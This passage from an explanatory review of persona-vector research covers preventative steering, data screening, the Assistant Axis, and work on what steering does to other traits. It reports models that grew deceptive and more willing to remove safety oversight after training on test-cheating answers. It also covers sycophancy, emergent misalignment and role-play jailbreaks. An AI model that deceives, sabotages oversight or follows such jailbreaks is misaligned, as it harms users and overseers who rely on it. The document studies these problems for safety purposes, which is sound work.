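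The chart has one panel for each kind of steering, and the reader didn't say which one they meant. The comment was a response to the claim about preventative steering, but an eight-point loss fits inference-time steering better, since Anthropic's caption mentions lost capabilities only for that kind. Later results also point that way. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tried preventative steering on the same two models and a larger Qwen model, with coefficients up to 3. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across coefficients for any given model and trait. However, they used the sycophancy and hallucination vectors, so these results don't settle the question for the evil vector.

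### Teaching a model new facts

In September 2025, Chen and Arditi published a follow-up that compared the two kinds of steering on a more ordinary task, teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct new facts without making it hallucinate more. A model can't easily distinguish a true statement it has never seen from an invented one. Training on new facts can therefore teach it the facts, teach it to make claims even when its confidence is low, or both.

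They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 facts about events after December 2023 and rephrase each one as 20 question-and-answer conversations. After fine-tuning, they tested the model on each fact with a question worded differently from those in training. They also had GPT-4.1-mini score 200 answers to other questions for hallucination. For each kind of steering, they looked for the coefficient that brought the hallucination score back to its level before training, about 20 out of 100:

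| Model | Coefficient | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | none | about 6% |
| Fine-tuned without steering | none | 93% |
| Fine-tuned, then steered at inference time | 2.0 | 37% |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |

(The first figure isn't zero because the model could guess some of the later events.)

Preventative steering kept 84% of what the model had gained from training, while inference-time steering kept 36%. MMLU scores also stayed about the same under preventative steering but dropped substantially under inference-time steering. This is the clearest evidence for preferring preventative steering, because it compares the methods at the same level of hallucination. However, the comparison covers only one model and one set of facts, and preventative steering's loss of 14 percentage points matters if the training was meant to teach those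 facts. Chen and Arditi described the side effects as minor, which seems to understate them slightly.

### Preventative steering on clean data

A developer often won't know whether a dataset would cause a bad trait, so it matters what preventative steering does when the dataset wouldn't cause one. In the made-up example, clean answers would be most likely at the model's existing projection of 1. Adding 2 would raise the projection to 3, training would change the weights to bring it back to 1, and removing the vector would leave it at −1. The model would end up with less of the trait than it started with, and it might change in other ways too.

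Another reader raised this worry, suspecting that the method would hurt performance more on normal data. The authors replied in the comments on Anthropic's forum summary with a preliminary test. They fine-tuned a model on correct medical answers while adding the evil vector with a coefficient of 3.0, which was enough to eliminate evil when a model was trained on answers with mistakes. The steered model scored 72.3 on MMLU, against 68.8 after the same training without steering and 72.4 for the original model. Its rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4%, as it did without steering.

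The follow-up tested this more thoroughly, with correct medical answers and with answers that the model had written itself. The self-written answers are a useful control because the model should have almost nothing to learn from them. MMLU scores barely changed in either case. Evil stayed near zero, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero. So the method pushes a model away from the trait even when the data is clean, which is consistent with the simple account. Less hallucination is welcome, but MMLU only tests knowledge, so it would miss other changes in behavior, such as the shifts in refusals of harmful requests that Tang and colleagues later found.

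### Predicting the effect of training data

The last use comes before any training. For each training example, the researchers let the original model write its own answer to the same prompt, and compare the two answers along the persona vector:

$$\text{projection difference} = \frac{(a_{\text{data}} - a_{\text{own}}) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $a_{\text{data}}$ is the average activation over the answer in the dataset, and $a_{\text{own}}$ is the average over the model's own answer. With the vector (3, 4) again, an answer with an average activation of (5, 5) has a projection of 7. If the model's own answer averages (3, 4), its projection is 5, and the difference is 2. The model's own projection is subtracted because some questions draw out a trait whatever the data contains. If the model would have flattered the user just as much without training, training on the example adds little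 flattery.

The projection difference, averaged over a dataset, predicted well which traits each of the team's datasets would cause. But the team had designed many of those datasets to cause the traits, so they also ran a more convincing test on ordinary data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. They fine-tuned models on the examples with the highest projection difference for a given trait, on those with the lowest, and on a random sample. Models trained on the highest examples showed more of the trait than those trained on the random sample, and models trained on the lowest usually showed less.

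The pattern held even after a language model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait. The method therefore picks up something that a filter reading the text would miss. Some requests for romantic or sexual roleplay scored high for sycophancy, for instance, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination. (A model that answers a vague question has to fill in the missing details, so this makes sense in hindsight.)

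Choosing the examples with the highest and lowest scores shows that the ranking works at its extremes, but not how accurate the forecast would be for a typical dataset, where most examples fall somewhere in between. The method also requires extra computation, because the model must write a new answer to every prompt in the data.

### What was new

The vectors themselves were not new. Panickssery and colleagues had built difference-of-means vectors for sycophancy and hallucination in 2023. They had also noticed that such a vector can serve as a detector, which is close to monitoring by projection. The persona vectors team added a systematic test and measured the projection before the response began. In its summary, Anthropic describes monitoring and control during deployment as "in accordance with prior work", and lists only preventative steering and the flagging of training data as new applications.

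Automation was a real but modest advance, because a language model had already done part of the work in earlier research. Panickssery and colleagues took most of their questions from existing datasets, but had GPT-4 write new ones for hallucination and refusal. With the new pipeline, a researcher can go from a one-sentence description of a trait to a tested vector. Zeng and colleagues have since used it on 53 traits, which would have required many multiple-choice questions under the earlier method.

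Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had already linked emergent misalignment to a direction for a character, the toxic persona latent, in June 2025. Anthropic's project extended the idea to sycophancy and hallucination as side effects of fine-tuning, and used open models that anyone can inspect.

Preventative steering has a close precedent in security vectors, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues proposed in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (2023). Security vectors are small sets of extra parameters rather than directions in activation space. The researchers trained them on 100 harmful examples until the model behaved harmfully, kept them on while fine-tuning the model's own weights on new data, and then switched them off. With this method, Llama 2 7B Chat did not learn the harmful behavior from 1,000 further harmful examples. When the data was mixed, it still learned a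 new task about as well as it did in ordinary fine-tuning.

Zhou and colleagues gave the same reason. Training changes a model in proportion to its errors, so a model that already produces the harmful answers has little left to learn from them. *Persona Vectors* also credited other recent research on changing activations during fine-tuning. It contributed a simpler version, in which the vector requires no training of its own, a single coefficient sets its strength, and the target can be a broad trait that never appears in the fine-tuning data.

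Predicting trait shifts from data looks like the most original part. OpenAI's team had suggested using SAE latents to audit datasets, but they measured the toxic persona latent after fine-tuning a model on each mixture of good and bad data. The projection difference gives an estimate for each example before any training, so a developer can remove the worst examples instead of discarding the whole dataset. *Concept Influence* (2026) builds on this use by combining such vectors with gradients to trace a model's behavior to its training data more accurately.

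### Named traits and unknown features

Because Anthropic's method starts from a named trait and OpenAI's from unlabeled latents, the two can find different things. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers that cheated on coding tests. The resulting model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more willing to remove safety oversight. The latent they found that most increased the sabotage of oversight responded to descriptions of crimes, which few people would think to include in a list of character traits.

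Searching has its own drawbacks, because it requires a large SAE for the model being studied and, in OpenAI's case, still depended on tests for known misbehavior. A persona vector comes with a label and takes a few hundred responses to build. However, the label can mislead, because a word like "evil" may cover several things that a model represents separately. In OpenAI's experiments, steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent led it to recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering it with a satire latent reduced its accuracy.

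Starting from named traits may be enough for routine checks. A developer could track the same twenty traits in every training run, and would then notice a model becoming evil even if nobody expected training on insecure code to cause it. A harmful change that matches none of the twenty could still go unnoticed.

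## How later researchers extended and tested persona vectors

The first tests of monitoring used system prompts that openly encouraged or discouraged a trait. In 2026, Christina Lu, Jack Lindsey and three colleagues studied a subtler change, in which a chatbot gradually slips out of its usual character during a conversation. They did this work through Anthropic's Fellows program and MATS, which both train AI safety researchers.

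### The Assistant Axis

Lu's team prompted three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. They recorded each model's activations across many responses to get one vector per character. They then took the difference between the mean for the default assistant and the mean for the other characters, and called this direction the Assistant Axis.

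The axis also lined up with the direction along which the 275 vectors varied most, with consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. The main difference between characters inside these models is therefore how much they resemble the assistant. The axis looked very similar in the base versions of some of the models, so chat training seems to build the assistant partly out of characters already represented in the base model.

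The researchers tracked the models' positions on the axis through thousands of simulated conversations. According to Anthropic, the models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code, but drifted steadily away from it when users disclosed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. Models rarely complied with harmful requests when they were near the assistant end and did so more often when they were far from it, though many of the characters far from that end were harmless.

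To limit drift, the team used activation capping, which changes an activation only when it leaves the normal range along the axis. If $u$ is the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is the lowest normal projection, an activation $a$ that has drifted too far becomes

$$a' = a + (\tau - a \cdot u)\,u$$

For example, if the lowest normal projection is 4 and the current one is 1, capping moves the activation 3 units along the axis. If the current projection is 5, capping leaves the activation unchanged. Ordinary steering would shift the activation in both cases.

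The team tested the axis on 1,100 jailbreaks, many of which told the model to play a character willing to break the rules. Capping cut harmful responses by roughly half without lowering scores on capability tests. It also stopped Qwen from encouraging a simulated user's delusions in one long conversation. However, nobody has shown that real conversations drift as the simulated ones did.

### Which traits can be steered

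Zeng and colleagues tested how far the original method extends beyond the few traits it started with. Their 53 traits covered general personality, therapy, elementary teaching and work as an autonomous agent. They scored each trait from 0 to 100 in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, first without steering and then with a coefficient of 2.5, and sorted the traits into three classes:

| Class | Score without steering | Gain from steering | Traits in Qwen3-8B | Traits in gpt-oss-20b |
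|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 points or less | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | below 70 | 10 points or more | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | below 70 | 10 points or less, or no usable vector | 1 | 6 |

(The six intractable traits in gpt-oss-20b include evil, for which the standard extraction failed.)

All nine agent traits, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. So were six of the therapy traits, all of which a psychologist who hadn't seen the results had marked as desirable. Steering most strongly affected exaggerated or unwelcome styles, such as hyperbole, rudeness and hallucination. Zeng and colleagues concluded that persona vectors are more useful for mapping what training has done to a model than for controlling it.

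However, the map may be possible to make without the vectors. The score without steering was enough to predict the class of 92.5% of the traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Using only this score would save time, since a full test of one trait takes around 13 hours on a GPU, but its accuracy also means that the classes mostly reflect how the model behaves without steering.

The researchers also added two vectors at once, testing all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, and only one did in 67. In the remaining 40, both scored more than 20 points lower than when steered separately. All 40 came from the 120 pairs in which both traits were steerable. The team tested pairs only at full strength, so weaker combinations might work better. They also didn't compare the pairs with random vectors of the same length.

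### Steering inside reinforcement learning

*VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses steering to teach a model a behavior it rarely shows. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. If none of the answers shows the desired behavior, training can't reinforce it.

VSPO (vector-steered policy optimization) therefore steers the answers in each group by different amounts. The reward for an answer is

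$$r = r_0 + \alpha\beta$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for the task itself, $\beta$ is the steering coefficient used for that answer, and $\alpha$ sets how much the behavior counts. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\alpha$ is 1. A group of five might look like this:

| Coefficient | Correct? | Reward | Difference from the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | no | −0.30 | −0.70 |
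| −0.15 | yes | 0.85 | +0.45 |
| 0 | no | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| 0.15 | yes | 1.15 | +0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.30 | −0.10 |

Training reinforces the two correct answers, and most of all the one steered toward the behavior.

VSPO uses a vector to generate answers, then trains the model to give those answers without the vector, which puts the behavior into the weights. Preventative steering also adds a vector during training, but does so to keep a trait out of the weights.

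In one test, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B questions along with misleading claims from the user. The original model answered 23.6% correctly, and VSPO raised this to 64.2%. In another, they used VSPO to train the model to write for experts. Its expertise score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 26.3 to 64.3, and its accuracy rose from 44.0% to 75.4%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded expert-sounding answers directly reached an expertise score of 30.6.

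The extra reward depends on the coefficient, not on what the answer says, so if the vector produces something other than the intended behavior, training will reinforce that instead. Zhang and colleagues name vector quality as a key limitation of the method.

### Does a vector change only its trait?

Tang and colleagues found that preventative steering against hallucination had the side effect of making models much less likely to comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that causes hallucination, with and without the hallucination vector, and tested them on the harmful requests in HarmBench. At a coefficient of 3, the share of successful attacks fell from 72.3% to 4.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 91.2% to 6.3% on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 61.0% to 22.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. Hallucination stayed at 70% or above in all three. Most of the drop in successful attacks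 came at coefficients up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96%.

Training on the hallucination data appears to have weakened refusal by itself, since attacks succeeded much less often on models trained on the sycophancy data (20% for Qwen2.5-7B). The hallucination vector may have prevented some of that damage, which would explain why it affected refusal more than hallucination without implying that it is badly named. Tang and colleagues didn't run HarmBench on the original models, so it is unclear whether steering restored the old level of refusal or exceeded it.

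Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. Successful attacks on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9% for Llama and fell from 20% to 14% for the smaller Qwen model. For the larger Qwen model, they began and ended at 48%, while compliance with unsafe requests on a different benchmark rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences could be noise. The team also steered only one layer per model, and steering more layers might suppress the traits better. Still, the hallucination effect is too large and consistent across models to dismiss, and the MMLU scores did not reveal it.

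Steering a model against sycophancy may also reduce justified agreement. Buchan (2026) tested this in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, using a difference-of-means vector on Llama 3 8B. Steering against sycophancy made the model less likely to agree with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. The model represented flattery and factual agreement differently, but the vector overlapped equally with both representations.

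This may depend on the model. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used a CAA vector to steer Qwen 3 32B away from sycophancy, then checked its answers to eight true and eight false claims. The model got all 16 right, as it had without steering, but 16 claims are too few to rule out a modest effect.

Vectors for different traits can also have much the same effect. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes five vectors for traits of AI agents, including persistence, tool use and deference to the user. All five mainly made the model more autonomous. The persistence vector changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and persistence by only 0.52. The vectors weren't interchangeable, since one led to constant web searches and another to running code. They came from a different procedure than persona vectors,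 but any set of trait vectors would be worth checking for the same overlap.

### Does steering produce the behavior people want?

Even a vector that changes only its intended trait may not solve the developer's problem. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, examined this using Reddit posts asking for personal advice. Three leading chat models offered reassurance in at least 91% of their replies, compared with 46% of the human replies that the community had rated highly. Good advice sometimes has to challenge the person asking, so sycophancy seems the obvious trait to remove.

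Subtracting the sycophancy persona vector from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct raised the share of replies that pushed back constructively only from 16% to 20%, among posts that a judge model labeled as warranting pushback. Kumar and colleagues point out that a less agreeable reply can be contemptuous instead of constructive; a sycophancy vector does not distinguish between the two.

Steering may have fallen short at first because the team chose the wrong trait. When they built a vector from examples of constructive pushback, the model pushed back in 39% of the cases that warranted it, while unwarranted pushback rose from 1% to 5%. But the examples came from models that the team had already trained to give better advice, and the best of those models pushed back in 51% of the cases that warranted it. Steering also didn't reliably improve the quality of the advice, and some of the steering tests reused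 posts from which the team had built the vectors.

The model's activations already contained the information needed for better advice. A simple classifier reading them before the model wrote anything could identify 75% of the situations that called for a challenge, but the model's replies included one in only 5% of those situations. A fixed vector pushes every reply the same way, while good advice requires pushing only some of them.

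Kelkar and colleagues found that vectors can reduce sycophancy even if they weren't built for that purpose. They took ready-made vectors for a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate from the Assistant Axis project and compared them with a CAA vector built from about 2,000 pairs of answers about sycophancy. They measured sycophancy by how strongly a model preferred the answer that matched the user's opinion on a philosophical question. On average, the three role vectors achieved 68% of the CAA vector's reduction in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B.

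The evidence from Qwen is weaker because random vectors of the same length also reduced its sycophancy. The role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations better than the random average, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma. Vectors for agreeable roles, such as a peacekeeper, didn't reliably increase sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues did not test the original sycophancy persona vector, so it might work better than the role vectors.

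The right strength also depends on whether the model is used for chat or as an agent. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in agents that use tools over several turns. For each setting, Pinto tried a range of coefficients and estimated the one that produced half of the maximum effect. The vectors still worked in agents, but Gemma 3 12B needed only 62% of the strength used in chat, while Llama 3.1 8B needed about 21% more. The increase for Llama was no longer statistically clear under a stricter analysis. A coefficient tuned in chat could therefore be too strong or too weak when the same model is used as an agent.

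### Is the direction a real unit of the model?

The role vectors in Kelkar's study were nearly at right angles to the CAA vector, although both reduced sycophancy. This makes it harder to claim that a model has a single sycophancy direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues against the underlying assumption that directions correspond to concepts.

On that assumption, lengthening a vector should strengthen the same concept, and adding two vectors should produce both concepts. Hewitt built counterexamples to both claims in ordinary language models. One vector steered a model toward four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending only on the coefficient. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered toward a different task, but their sum steered toward an unrelated third task.

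The best reply is that Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely, whereas a persona vector is an average of activations the model actually produced. Hewitt sees no reason to call averages more natural, notes that trained vectors usually steer better, and challenges anyone who disagrees to define "natural" precisely.

The experiments show that a direction can have several unrelated meanings, though Hewitt accepts that some directions may still behave linearly. Scaling mostly works for persona vectors, since larger coefficients generally produce more of a steerable trait until the text breaks down. Adding vectors together works less well. The 40 pairs that weakened each other in Zeng's audit were ordinary difference-of-means vectors, which nobody had trained to produce unexpected effects. Two traits fading is much less strange than an unrelated behavior appearing, but it still means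 that one can't predict a combination's effect by adding the effects of its parts.

Neurons, the individual components of a layer, are another candidate for the model's real units. If they are, a persona vector may be better understood as a summary of many neurons than as a unit itself. A summary can still be useful for monitoring the model without tracking each neuron, but there is less reason to expect that changing it will affect only one trait.

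### Why preventative steering works

The usual explanation of preventative steering is that the added vector already supplies the trait, so training has no reason to build it into the weights. Experiments on a related method, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), suggest a second way to get a similar result. CAFT removes a chosen direction from the activations throughout fine-tuning. For a direction $u$ of length 1, each activation becomes

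$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u$$

This changes the activations that later layers receive and also blocks the training signal along $u$, because moving $a$ in that direction no longer changes $a'$. Preventative steering only changes the activations, since adding a constant vector lets the training signal through unchanged.

CAFT changes a model's activations during fine-tuning and also blocks part of the training signal. The CAFT paper tests these two effects separately in a Qwen model and a Mistral model. Changing the activations while letting the full training signal through made one model almost as well behaved as full CAFT did, but left the other as misaligned as ordinary fine-tuning did. In the second model, blocking that part of the signal without changing the activations recovered most of the benefit. The researchers don't know why a different effect dominates in each model.

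This doesn't refute the usual explanation, because removing a direction differs from adding the bad trait. Setting the projection to zero could push a model toward misalignment or away from it, depending on where its activations normally lie. Another researcher predicted that zeroing the projection pushes toward misalignment in the model where changing the activations was enough, which would make CAFT a form of preventative steering there. The researcher also suggested that preventative steering suits traits the model can already express, as in emergent misalignment, and that removing the direction may be better when the model would have to learn the bad behavior from scratch.

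Blocking the training signal along a vector helps only if fine-tuning would otherwise have used that direction, so researchers first have to find out which directions fine-tuning changes. Preventative steering could in principle work with any vector that produces the same bad behavior, even one that ordinary fine-tuning would not have used. If so, preventative steering doesn't require a persona vector to be one of the model's real units.
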